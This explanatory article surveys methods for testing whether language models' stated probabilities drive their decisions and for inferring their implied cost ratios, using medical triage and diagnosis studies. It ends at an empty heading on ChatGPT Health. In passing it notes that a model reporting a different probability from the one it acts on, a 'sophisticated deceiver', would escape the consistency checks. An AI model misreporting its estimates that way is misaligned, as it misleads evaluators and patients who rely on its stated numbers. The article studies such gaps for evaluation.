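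An evaluator should ask for the decision in a new conversation that includes the same evidence but not the model's earlier answer. Asking people for a probability can change what they do next, and they cannot forget the question, whereas a model in a new conversation has no record of it. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) shows how closely models follow a judgement they have just written down. Twelve models had to classify a question as knowable or unknowable before acting. When the prompt contained the most evidence, they labelled the question unknowable 90% of the time, and after doing so they committed to an answer in only 4 of 910 cases. Elsewhere in the study, two models committed on every unknowable question. Asking for the probability and the decision together may therefore produce a consistency that disappears in ordinary use.

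Asking for a model's probability in a separate context can give an estimate that doesn't match its performance during the task. In *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), models played Regent Chess, a game with hidden information. Their confidence on isolated positions overstated their performance in real games by 28.4 points in one seat and 41.2 in another. For a long task, the separate context should contain everything the model will have seen by the time it decides, including its own earlier steps.

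One answer is not enough, because models' answers vary from run to run. Yamin and colleagues asked each question five times, and the answers had a standard deviation of nearly 10 percentage points on average. Averaging five independent answers cuts the error from this source to about 4 points, and averaging twenty cuts it to about 2. Even an error of 4 points is large next to a threshold of 9%, and it carries over into any cost ratio inferred from the choices. Repeating the decision too shows how often the model acts, which is more informative than a single yes or no.

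Some of this variation comes from the model's reasoning. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about each case five times, then drew five probabilities from each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which reasoning the model had produced. Probabilities also generally predicted choices better when both continued from the same reasoning. An evaluator can therefore copy one piece of reasoning into two contexts and ask for the probability in one and the decision in the other, so that neither answer influences the other. However, reasoning about likelihood may steer the decision more than it would in normal use.

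### A scoring rule that rewards the honest number

The evaluator can also tell the model how its probability will be scored. The usual choice is the quadratic rule, which charges the squared distance between the report and what happened. For a report of q, the penalty is (1 − q)² if the event occurs and q² if it does not. A forecaster who thinks the probability is p expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

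The last term does not depend on the report, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who thinks the risk is 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 20%, 0.20 for reporting 0% and 0.25 for reporting 50%.

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting more certainty than they have. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome (0 or 1), a forecaster who believes the probability is 20% expects a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 20% but only 0.20 for reporting 0%.

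Telling a model about a score does not obviously give it an incentive, and Yamin and colleagues doubt that anyone can credibly create one in a simulation. They use the scoring rule mainly as a consistency check. If a model's stated probability reflects something stable, adding a sentence about scoring should not change it much. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the change was about as large as the ordinary variation between runs. For Meta's Llama 4 Scout, it was 22 points, compared with an ordinary variation of 10.

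### Two checks on the number

A model's stated probability can be stable and still be unrelated to what the model recommends. Yamin and colleagues propose two checks for whether they are related. The independence check tests whether knowing the model's choice helps predict the outcome once its probability is known. The monotonicity check tests whether choices shift in one direction as the probability rises. The table illustrates both checks with three invented models. Each row starts from 100 callers to whom the model gave the same probability.

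| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred, out of 100 callers put at 5% | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Referred, out of 100 callers put at 20% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Referred, out of 100 callers put at 60% | 95 | 95 | 90 |
| Emergencies among the 50 referred at 20% | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| Emergencies among the 50 held at 20% | 10 | 2 | 10 |

Model A passes both checks. Among the callers it put at 20%, those it referred were no sicker than those it held, so its choice adds nothing to the number:

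Pr(emergency | stated probability, choice) = Pr(emergency | stated probability)

Model B fails the independence check. It gave 100 callers the same 20% probability of an emergency, yet 36% of those it referred had one, against 4% of those it did not refer. Its decisions therefore reflected information about the callers that its stated probability left out. The model may round its estimates coarsely, or it may use a symptom when deciding that it ignores when reporting a probability. In either case, a cost ratio calculated from the 20% would be wrong, because the choices did not depend on that figure alone.

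Model C fails the monotonicity check because it refers 70% of callers at a stated risk of 5%, but only 50% at 20%, and 90% at 60%. No pair of costs would justify this pattern, so an evaluator can't infer a cost ratio from it.

When a model can defer, the share of cases in which it takes a given action may properly rise and then fall as its stated risk increases. The check therefore weights each action by how much better it turns out when the event is real than when it is not. With the earlier penalties of 10 for a missed event, 2 for a false alarm and 1 for deferring, the weights are −10 for holding, 0 for deferring and 2 for referring. Suppose a model holds 80% of callers and defers 20% at a low stated risk. At a middling risk it holds 20%, defers 70% and refers 10%, and at a high risk it defers 20% and refers 80%. Deferral rises and then falls, but the average weight rises from −8 to −1.8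 to 1.6, so the model passes. An evaluator who does not know how the model weighs the outcomes looks for any set of weights under which the average always rises with the stated risk.

That freedom makes the check lenient. A model that referred the safest callers and held the sickest would also pass, since its choices shift steadily in one direction. An evaluator who knows what a referral is for should require the model to favor referring sicker callers.

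Neither check tests whether the stated probability is correct. Model A would still pass if 35% of the callers it put at 20% had emergencies, in both the referred and the held group. The checks leave out accuracy deliberately, because an agent can act faithfully on a mistaken estimate. Yamin and colleagues prove that any decision-maker that leans towards the option with the higher expected value must satisfy both conditions if it uses the probability it states. The proofs allow for partly random choices and assume nothing about the decision-maker's costs.

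A model can fail this check for more than one reason. Suppose it honestly underestimates the risk for older callers and also thinks a missed emergency is worse for them. Among callers to whom it assigns a 20% risk, it will refer more of the older ones, and more of the older ones will turn out to be ill. Its outputs will look the same as those of a model that knows the true risk for older callers but doesn't report it. The framework rules out the first explanation by assuming that how bad a decision is depends only on the action and the outcome, not on the caller's age.

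Passing both checks does not prove that the model holds the belief it reports. Random numbers paired with random choices satisfy the independence check, so that check is not enough on its own. Even together, the checks show only that some near-rational decision-maker who held the stated probabilities could have produced the same data. A model that always reported half the probability it used would pass both. If its real threshold were 10%, it would appear to be 5%, and an evaluator would infer a cost ratio of 19 instead of 9. Yamin and colleagues compare passing to a failed attempt at disproof, and note that the checks would not detect a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver.

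### Results on four diagnostic tasks

Yamin and colleagues ran the checks on structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. They drew the heart and diabetes cases from large patient and survey datasets, and the other two from Bayesian networks that a paediatric expert had built. The models were GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model answered 200 cases per task, five times each, and could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

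All 16 combinations of model and task failed the independence check in the strict statistical sense. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the true diagnosis from the stated probability, then added the language model's choice and recorded how much the squared prediction error fell. If the stated probability captured everything the choice reveals about the diagnosis, the error would not fall. The table gives averages over the four tasks. The monotonicity margin is the smallest rise in the average weight from one band of stated risk to the next.

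| Model | Fall in error once the choice is known | Monotonicity margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

The results differed widely between tasks. For DeepSeek R1, the choice reduced the error by 22% on heart disease and not at all on diabetes. Only Llama and GPT-5 with high reasoning had averages clearly above zero. Recalibrating the stated probabilities against the true outcomes did not remove the dependence and often increased it, so poor calibration does not explain it.

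The models did better on monotonicity. Choices rose clearly with the stated probability in 9 of the 16 combinations, and in 6 more the data were consistent with either a rise or a flat stretch. Only Llama on fever failed outright. Llama had the second-highest margin even though its probabilities were the poorest summaries, so the two checks detect different faults.

The design is limited because the decision prompt asked whether the patient was "likely" to have the condition and attached no consequences to the answer. This is close to asking for the probability a second time. The model's answers may match its stated probabilities less often when it must decide whether to recommend a biopsy or an ambulance.

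The researchers also tested whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another. If a model estimates that half of patients like this one have jaundice, and that the risk is 40% with jaundice and 20% without, its overall risk estimate should be 30%. All the models broke this rule far more than a statistical baseline did, and none was reliably better than the others. A model's probabilities can therefore guide its choices reasonably well even when they are inconsistent.

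### Bets against stated confidence

Bets are a harsher test, because the right side of a bet follows from the bettor's probability and the market price. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely should bet on it when the market price implies 45%. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, took 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. They asked seven models for their confidence, then showed them the market price and gave them $100 to bet according to their beliefs.

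Each model bet at most 79% of the time on the side its confidence favoured, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet against that side in most cases. Most of the models understood the task. When the question was a fair coin toss at a market price of 25% or 75%, GPT-4o and both versions of Gemini 2.5 bet the ideal amount every time.

Noise cannot explain why most bets contradict the model's stated probability. If a model formed a slightly different estimate when betting, it would land on the wrong side of the price at most half the time. Partial deference to the market cannot explain it either, since a bettor who moves from 60% towards a market price of 45% without passing it should still bet on the event. When Pal and colleagues changed the payoff formula, the models' bets agreed with one another about 90% of the time, so the bets followed something consistent that the elicited confidence did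 not capture.

In one version, the researchers measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the single letters T and F, a method that was badly calibrated in their tests. They accept that poor measurement could account for some of the gap, but think it equally plausible that the models have no fixed internal confidence to measure.

Two further experiments found milder inconsistency. Models with a search tool that always returned the right answer used it only somewhat more often when their confidence was low. When a user told them they were wrong, they kept confident answers somewhat more often than doubtful ones. GPT-4o mini did this most consistently, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. Across all the experiments, calibration and consistency were only weakly correlated (0.17 on average), so calibration scores cannot replace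 a direct check of choices against stated probabilities.

Other experiments found different problems. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models received work contracts one at a time, estimated their chance of success and decided whether to accept. Their decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, and they did badly mainly because the estimates were too high. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), by contrast, models often stated their uncertainty accurately but then acted as if errors hardly mattered, even when the penalties were severe. Such a model could pass both of Yamin and colleagues' checks, which test whether probability and choice are linked but not whether the decision threshold is sensible.

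### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treat each probability a model states as an imperfect measure of an underlying quantity, and ask whether a single number per case can explain all of the model's answers about that case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf (in which players try to identify a hidden enemy), and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked each of nine models 16 questions about every case, three about how likely the event was and 13 that required a decision.

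They then fitted a statistical model in which the chance of acting rises with the hidden number z:

log-odds of acting = a + b × (log-odds of z), with b above zero

Each question has its own a and b, which set the threshold at which the model acts half the time. On new cases, the researchers inferred the hidden number z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number made no noticeable improvement. For the most capable models, the answer to one plain request for a probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. For weaker models, it had considerably less.

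Much of the apparent conflict with Pal and colleagues comes from what each study counts as consistent. A model that accepts a bet only when its estimate is far above the break-even point is inconsistent by Pal and colleagues' standard. Smolin and Wilder allow each question its own threshold, so they count the same model as coherent but cautious about betting. They did find this caution in weaker models, which often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in terms of costs. The effect largely vanished in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, and the models that Pal and colleagues tested are all older.

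The good predictions are somewhat weaker evidence than they seem, for two reasons. All 16 questions concern the same patient, so even a model that responded only to age would give answers that predict one another. Four of the decision prompts also name a probability threshold, which practically tells the model to estimate a probability before choosing. The stronger evidence is that, for the most capable models, a fit on two areas accurately predicted decisions in the third, and a fit on two wordings of the decision predicted decisions under the remaining one.

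### Whether a model has beliefs at all

A sceptic can object that a language model has outputs but no beliefs. On this view, a stated 20% and a referral are separate pieces of text, so it is a category mistake to ask whether the referral uses the 20%. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) answers the question in its title with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that people predict animals' behaviour accurately by working out what the animals believe, whatever is going on inside them. Smolin and Wilder similarly ask only whether treating a model as holding a belief predicts what it will do. They accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the model has the belief.

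The behavioural reply is mostly sufficient for an evaluator. A hospital's printed triage protocol has no beliefs either, yet anyone who knows the risk of the patients it sends in can work out the threshold it applies, and that threshold matters to the patients. The two checks test only whether a model's stated probability accounts for its choices. If the probability fails these checks, the evaluator should not compute a cost ratio from it, whether or not the model has beliefs.

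The objection still matters when evaluators generalize. Without a stable state behind the outputs, a pattern found with one set of prompts may not hold with another. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) found consistent answers on the questions it tested, but concedes that this is evidence of belief only for those who accept question-answering as the measure. Smolin and Wilder's results add a practical difficulty, since two runs of one model can reach different probabilities for the same patient after different reasoning. An evaluator who reports a single probability for "the model" is therefore reporting an average over many runs, while each user gets advice from only one.

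## Recovering the cost ratio implied by the model's choices

When a model's stated probabilities account for its choices reasonably well, an evaluator can infer the implied cost ratio from those choices. If the model switches from holding to acting at a consistent probability, the evaluator can convert that threshold directly into a cost ratio. A model whose answers vary from run to run has no clean threshold, so the evaluator needs a description of choice that allows for randomness.

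### Adding noise to the threshold rule

Economists use random utility models for this purpose. Such a model assumes that the decision-maker takes the option with the lowest cost, where each option's cost is the sum of an expected cost and a random amount. The expected cost follows from the probability of the event and the costs of the two errors. The random amount covers everything the observer cannot see, such as the effect of a particular phrase in the case or chance variation between runs. The decision-maker therefore usually, but not always, takes the option with the lower expected cost.

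How often it does so depends on the distribution of the random amounts. Analysts usually assume a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, which makes the algebra simple. The result is the logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the early 1970s:

chance of acting = e^(−cost of acting) / (e^(−cost of acting) + e^(−cost of holding))

The costs in this formula are the expected ones. Dividing the chance of acting by the chance of holding gives the odds, and the logarithm of the odds is simply the cost of holding minus the cost of acting. Holding costs p × c_FN on average and acting costs (1 − p) × c_FP, so

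log-odds of acting = p × c_FN − (1 − p) × c_FP = −c_FP + p × (c_FP + c_FN)

The log-odds of acting are linear in p, with intercept −c_FP and slope c_FP + c_FN, where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm and c_FN is the cost of a miss. The log-odds are zero, so the model acts half the time, when p equals c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), the expected-cost threshold. The model acts less than half the time below this threshold and more than half the time above it.

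Suppose a model estimates a 5% probability of the event for 100 callers and 30% for another 100, and refers 20 of the first group and 83 of the second. The log-odds of referral are ln(20/80) = −1.39 at 5% and ln(83/17) = 1.59 at 30%. A line through these points has a slope of about 12 and an intercept of about −2. The intercept is the negative of the false-alarm cost, and the slope is the sum of the false-alarm and missed-event costs, so a false alarm costs about 2 and a missed event about 12 − 2 = 10. The referral threshold is about 2/12, or 1/6, and the implied cost ratio is about 5.

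With callers at many different probabilities, the points will not all lie on one line, so the evaluator estimates the costs by maximum likelihood. For any candidate pair of costs, the formula gives the probability of each choice the model made, and the evaluator picks the pair that maximizes the product of those probabilities.

### What the choices cannot reveal

Suppose a second model has an intercept of −4 and a slope of 24. Its threshold is 4/24, or 1/6, and its cost ratio is 5, both the same as the first model's, but it chooses more consistently. It refers 17% of callers at a 10% risk and 69% at a 20% risk, where the first model refers 31% and 60%. The second model may weigh both errors twice as heavily, or it may weigh them the same and have half as much noise in its choices. Both explanations predict identical choices, because the formula depends only on the costs divided by the size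 of the noise. Analysts therefore fix the noise at 1 and interpret only the ratio of the costs. The second model's fitted costs of 4 and 20 are not evidence that it gives more weight to patients' safety than the first.

The implied cost ratio also depends on whether the model acts on the probability it reports. Suppose the first model reports a probability p but acts on q, which is twice p. Its line, −2 + 12p, is then −2 + 6q. The cost of a false alarm is still 2, but the two costs now add up to 6, so a missed event costs 4. The threshold becomes 1/3 and the cost ratio becomes 2, although the same 200 answers fit either ratio.

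With deferral as a third option, the chance of each action is still proportional to e raised to minus its expected cost. For the earlier caller at 20%, the expected costs are 2 for holding, 1.6 for referring and 1 for deferring, so the logit model predicts deferral 52% of the time, referral 29% and holding 19%. The evaluator estimates two cost ratios, one of a missed event to a false alarm and one of a deferral to a false alarm.

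### Four diagnosis tasks

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) fitted the three-action version to language models' diagnoses. They used the same four tasks and four model configurations as in their study of stated probabilities. For heart disease and diabetes, they based the reference probability on how often the condition occurred among at least 300 similar patients.

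The researchers again asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. For the decision, they first asked the model whether it could decide if the patient was likely to have the condition, which let it defer. They then asked which diagnosis it would choose if it had to. They collected decisions with the patient's description alone, with the model's own stated probability added, with the reference probability added, and with a set of costs added. Separately, they asked each model what the costs of a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral should be, once for the condition in general and once for particular patients.

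The consistency score measures how well a set of costs describes a model by counting how often the model took the action with the lowest expected cost for the patient. This score is stricter than the logit model. For the caller at 20%, only deferral counts as correct, but a model that followed the logit rule perfectly would defer just 52% of the time. The table gives the scores, averaged over the four tasks.

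| Model | Self-reported costs, general | Self-reported costs, per patient | Fitted costs, description alone | Fitted costs, own probability added | Fitted costs, reference probability added | Fitted costs, stated costs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 77.3% |
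| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 73.7% |

When the prompt contained only the patient's description, models deferred almost every time in several of the settings, and the fitted cost of a deferral was close to zero. Yamin and colleagues interpret this as the models penalizing wrong diagnoses so heavily that they defer by default. The prompt suggests simpler explanations. It attached no cost to deferring, and its sample reply, included to show the format, was from a model that could not decide. In the prompts that added a probability or a set of costs, the sample reply was from a model that could decide. The tasks may also encourage deferral, since a thermometer shows whether a child has a fever better than any diagnosis from a description.

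When a model defers on nearly every patient, its choices give little evidence about the ratio that matters most, the cost of a missed event relative to a false alarm. If it defers on 195 of 200 patients, any two error costs that are much larger than the cost of deferring will fit those 195 choices about equally well, so the estimated ratio depends on the other five. Frequent deferral also makes consistency easy to achieve, because a model that always defers scores 100% as long as its fitted cost of deferring is near zero. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 98.6% on diabetes, but that doesn't necessarily mean it weighed the harms precisely. A fair baseline for these scores is the accuracy of always predicting the model's most common answer.

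### What models report about their own costs

All four models reported a higher ratio of missed-case cost to false-alarm cost than their choices implied. At both reasoning levels, GPT-5 also overstated the cost of deferring. Averaged over the tasks, the models' reported costs matched 24% to 60% of their decisions, while the fitted costs matched 61% to 82%.

The comparison somewhat favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to explain the same decisions that the score then counts. Still, in 4 of the 16 combinations of model and task, at least one of the two self-reports matched more decisions than the fitted costs did, and three of those four involved Llama. This can happen because maximum likelihood selects the costs that make the full set of choices most probable under the noisy rule, and those are not always the costs that produce the most exact matches.

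The wording of the question also matters. The researchers asked what the costs "should be" for someone designing a clinical decision support system, which invites the model to give an ideal more than to describe how it makes decisions. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated preferences, which tend to reflect ideals and socially desirable answers, and revealed preferences, which appear in choices. A gap between the two is common in people and does not require a failure of self-knowledge, but it is still a practical problem for a hospital that asks a model how it weighs errors and plans around the answer.

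In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that the size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences depends heavily on how models are asked. When models could abstain from choosing, they stayed neutral so often that the correlation between the two fell to around zero or below. The diagnosis tasks also let models defer, which may explain part of the mismatch in that study.

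### Prompts that move the costs

Adding a probability to the prompt made the models more decisive, so the fitted cost of deferring rose. This happened even when the number was the model's own estimate, which should not affect a decision-maker already using that estimate. Consistency also rose, to between 85% and 100% with the model's own number and between 90% and 99% with the reference probability. Scores that high are easier to reach when the prompt contains a number, since a model can apply a cut-off to it. The sample reply also changed, which may account for some of the extra decisiveness. Either way, the implied cost ratio depends on the prompt as well as the model, so an evaluator should measure it with the prompt that users will meet.

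Yamin and colleagues then tried to steer the model by stating the costs of each outcome in the prompt, and fitted its costs again from its new decisions. They measured progress towards the stated ratio on a logarithmic scale, where 0 is the starting ratio and 1 is the stated ratio. If a model starts at a ratio of 2 and the prompt states a ratio of 8, a new ratio of 4 scores 0.5, because it is one of the two doublings from 2 to 8. A new ratio of 16 scores 1.5, and a ratio of 1 scores −0.5.

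The implied ratios usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too much. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land near the target (between 0.8 and 1.2), and it moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, it most often moved too little, and it moved the wrong way in 25% of settings. Llama was the most likely to overshoot, and DeepSeek was the most likely to move the wrong way. Wrong-way movement was more common for the ratio of missed cases to false alarms than for the cost of deferring.

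Some of these reversals may be trivial. The scale divides by the distance between the starting ratio and the target, so a model that starts at 7 when the target is 8 and ends at 6 scores about −1.2, although its advice has barely changed. A reversal that starts far from the target is more worrying, because a hospital that wrote its priorities into the prompt would end up with a model further from them than before.

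### Predicting the gain from steering

If a model's choices come from a set of probabilities and a set of costs, an evaluator should be able to predict how much changing either one will help. Yamin and colleagues tested this by calculating how much the total loss under the costs stated in the prompt would fall if a perfectly rational agent made the change. They compared this prediction with the fall that the prompt actually produced.

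A model's implied cost ratio can move towards the stated one without changing any decision. For example, suppose the prompt gives a cost of 10 for a missed event and 1 for a false alarm, and the model starts with an implied cost ratio of 4, which means a threshold of 20%. Of 100 callers at a 15% risk, 15 have an emergency. Keeping them all at home costs 150, and referring them all costs 85. If the model adopted the stated costs, its threshold would fall to 9%, it would refer all 100 callers, and the loss would fall by 43%. If its ratio rose only to 5, its threshold would fall to 16.7%, all 100 callers would still stay at home, and the loss would not change.

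| Change to the prompt | What the prediction assumes | Correlation between predicted and actual gain |
|---|---|---|
| Stated costs | The model adopts the stated costs | 0.56 |
| Stated costs | The model adopts the costs fitted to its new decisions | 0.91 |
| Reference probability | The model uses it and keeps its old costs | −0.26 |
| Reference probability | The model uses it and adopts the costs fitted to its new decisions | 0.75 |

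The forecast with a correlation of 0.56 is the useful one, because an evaluator could calculate it before trying the prompt. Using the costs that the models adopted raises the correlation to 0.91, which suggests that most of the forecast's error came from models only partly following the stated costs. But this second prediction uses the decisions it is meant to predict, so it shows that the adopted costs summarize the new behaviour well and gives little evidence of how well that behaviour can be predicted in advance.

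The calculation did not correctly predict the gain from replacing the model's probability estimate with the correct one. Where it predicted a large gain, the actual gain tended to be slightly smaller than elsewhere. The correlation between predicted and actual gains reached 0.75 only when the researchers also let the costs change. Giving a model the correct probability therefore doesn't isolate the effect of better facts, because the prompt also changes how the model weighs the outcomes, especially the cost it assigns to deferring.

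### Noise in the stated probabilities

The fit treats each stated probability as exact, so run-to-run variation in those numbers biases the estimated cost ratio. This noise flattens the fitted line, pivoting it around the average case. Suppose a fifth of the variation in the stated probabilities is noise, so that the slope of 12 shrinks to about 9.6. If the average stated probability is 30%, the intercept moves from −2 to about −1.3, the threshold falls to 13%, and a cost ratio of 5 is estimated as 6.5. If the average is 10%, the same ratio is estimated as 4.5. The direction of the error therefore depends on which cases the evaluator chose.

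Yamin and colleagues tested whether noise in the probabilities affects the cost ratios by adding artificial noise and fitting the costs again. When the noise shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the typical ratio for decisions from the description alone changed by no more than 2.5%. They also replaced each single estimate with the average of five, which changed the ratios by less than 2%. The averaging is better evidence because it reduces the real noise in the estimates. The artificial noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, only about half the variation the models showed when they answered the same question repeatedly.

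Neither check detects a systematic error, such as a model that always reports half the probability it uses.

In another check, the models gave probabilities with the costs already in the prompt. The stated probabilities moved by 0.11 to 0.22, depending on the model, and for three of the four models they became poorer summaries of what the choices revealed. The median change in the implied cost ratio of missed cases to false alarms was between 0.12 and 0.20 for GPT-5 and DeepSeek and 0.59 for Llama. These results support asking for probabilities without mentioning costs, and suggest that Llama's ratios are less reliable than the others'.

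### The assumed form of the costs

The logit model also assumes a particular kind of randomness, and that assumption holds exactly when a language model must answer with a single token (a word or piece of a word). *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that the model then picks its token by McFadden's logit rule, with the network's internal scores for the options in place of utilities. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the output more random, therefore changes the noise but not the implied cost ratio. This does not guarantee that the scores follow expected cost. The same study found that responding coherently to the economic content of a choice was distinct from ignoring irrelevant features.

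A model might, for instance, have a habit of acting that has nothing to do with the harms. In their study of stated probabilities, Yamin and colleagues describe the logit as one member of a wider family of near-rational rules. Another member balances expected utility against departure from a default policy, which resembles how developers train many language models. A default adds a constant to the line:

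log-odds of acting = habit − c_FP + p × (c_FP + c_FN)

Suppose a model acts 73% of the time when both options have the same expected cost, which makes the constant 1. If its costs are 3 for a false alarm and 9 for a missed event, the intercept is −2 and the slope is 12. The fitted cost ratio would be 5, although the actual ratio is 3. The evaluator could detect this bias toward acting by doubling every stated cost. The threshold would stay at 16.7% for a model that only minimized expected cost, but this model's would rise to 5/24, or 21%, because the bias has less effect when the costs are larger.

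The fit also assumes the same costs for every patient, though a missed heart condition is probably worse for a 30-year-old than for a 90-year-old. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because costs that varied freely from patient to patient could fit any set of decisions, including random ones. Laidlaw and Russell suggest fitting the costs separately for groups chosen in advance, which still assumes the same costs within each group.

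*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) raises a more basic challenge. It tested a rule that must hold if a model's choices come from a single ranking with independent noise. If the model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Every language model tested broke this rule significantly on every dataset, including one of moral dilemmas, so no single ranking with independent noise could explain their choices. The models were asked which outcomes they preferred, not for diagnoses, so these results do not show that the clinical fits are wrong.

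A fitted line could mislead if the model uses different thresholds in different runs. For example, a model might follow a threshold of 9% in half its runs and 50% in the other half. It would then act on half the callers at any risk between those figures, and the fitted line would cross a 50% rate of acting somewhere in the middle, perhaps at a risk of 30%. That corresponds to a cost ratio of about 2, whereas the model's two thresholds correspond to ratios of 10 and 1. Before trusting the line, an evaluator should graph how often the model acts at each stated probability, which would show the flat stretch between the two thresholds.

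### Models that are only partly consistent

Yamin and colleagues argue that describing a model as having preferences is justified when the description predicts its behaviour, even if the model is not a perfect maximizer and departs from its own implied costs in a fifth to two-fifths of cases. Smolin and Wilder make a similar argument about beliefs. Yamin and colleagues' results support this for stated costs, where the forecast was moderately good, but not for probabilities, where costs fitted under one prompt did not carry over to another.

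*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether language models' judgements about goods and offers fit one dollar value per item, and found large inconsistencies. The answers depended on how the question was asked and which model answered. The paper argues that models should be compared with the people whose judgement they replace, since those people's stated valuations also shift with framing. A triage model whose implied cost ratio varies between 4 and 7 may be more consistent than the nurses on the same line, but someone would have to measure the nurses to know.

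The same study points out that a model could be perfectly consistent and still assign values that a person would not. For example, a model with a steady cost ratio of 0.5 would send callers to hospital only when their risk exceeded 67%, and estimating the ratio precisely would not make those decisions safer.

### Planning mistakes that look like preferences

Unlike a model making a single decision about one caller, an agent that orders tests, waits for results and then decides has to plan ahead, and an evaluator can mistake its planning failures for priorities. Suppose a test imposes a burden of 1 now and would spare the patient a harm of 3 several steps later. A model that gives later consequences less than a third of their weight will skip the test, and so will a model that plans perfectly but counts the harm as less than 1. An evaluator who sees only the skipped test and assumes good planning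 will conclude in either case that the model gives the harm little weight.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates a model's priorities and its mistakes together, using games rather than medical decisions. The model plays up to five rounds with a scripted partner whose rule it is given, and receives ten tokens each round. In one game, contributing tokens benefits the pair but lowers the contributor's own payoff. In another, the players may lose their savings if they contribute too little between them. In the third, they draw on a shared stock that collapses if they take too much. The choices in each game also affect an environmental measure that earns no tokens.

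On the side of preferences, they estimate how much weight the model gives to money, how it splits that weight between itself and its partner, and how much it cares about inequality and the environment. On the side of mistakes, they estimate five quantities: how heavily the model discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one step ahead, how closely it follows the values of its options, how much it tends to repeat its last move, and how often it lapses into a random choice. The chance of an action is then

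(1 − lapse rate) × [(1 − w) × (chance under full planning) + w × (chance under one-step planning)] + (lapse rate) / (number of actions)

where w is the probability that the model looks only one step ahead. Both chances inside the brackets come from a logit rule.

Three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, played the games under instructions that gave them 24 different sets of priorities. Estimating a model's preferences and mistakes together predicted its choices in unseen scenarios better than estimating only its preferences and assuming near-perfect planning. It also did better than estimating only the mistakes and assuming that the model had the priorities in its instructions. Parameters estimated from one game generally predicted choices in another at least as accurately as the intended priorities combined with optimal play, although they were not better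 on every measure.

They also found that, with no instructions about priorities, all three models split money about equally between themselves and others in 15 simple choice tasks but gave almost no weight to the partner's earnings in the games. Planning could not explain this gap, because it persisted in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan. A cost ratio that an evaluator obtains from short, isolated questions may therefore fail to describe the same model in a longer task, even if the model plans well.

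Abels and colleagues accept that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. Their starting assumptions favour good planning and consistent choice, so the method treats ambiguous behaviour as preference unless the data clearly indicate a mistake. They also told the models the partner's rule, because a wrong expectation about the partner could otherwise look like a preference. Estimates for the same instruction could differ widely between games. When models were told to care only about the environment, the estimated weight they gave it was 0.99 in the game of shared savings, 0.88 in the game of contributions and 0.42 in the game of the shared stock, where 1 is full weight.

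Their final-round comparison suggests a test for clinical agents. An evaluator can take the last decision of a long task, when no planning remains, put every earlier result into the prompt, and fit the cost ratio from that decision alone. If the ratio from the whole task is very different, the evaluator should check how well the model plans before attributing the difference to its priorities.

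## Telling poor judgement of risk from a poor threshold: emergency triage

A triage system that keeps seriously ill patients at home may be underestimating their risk, or it may estimate the risk correctly but have too high a threshold for sending anyone to hospital. Better medical judgement would fix the first fault, but the second requires a lower threshold. A 2026 dispute over ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, shows how an evaluator can tell the two faults apart, and how uncertain the answer remains when nobody outside the company can question the system directly.

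### The ChatGPT Health study

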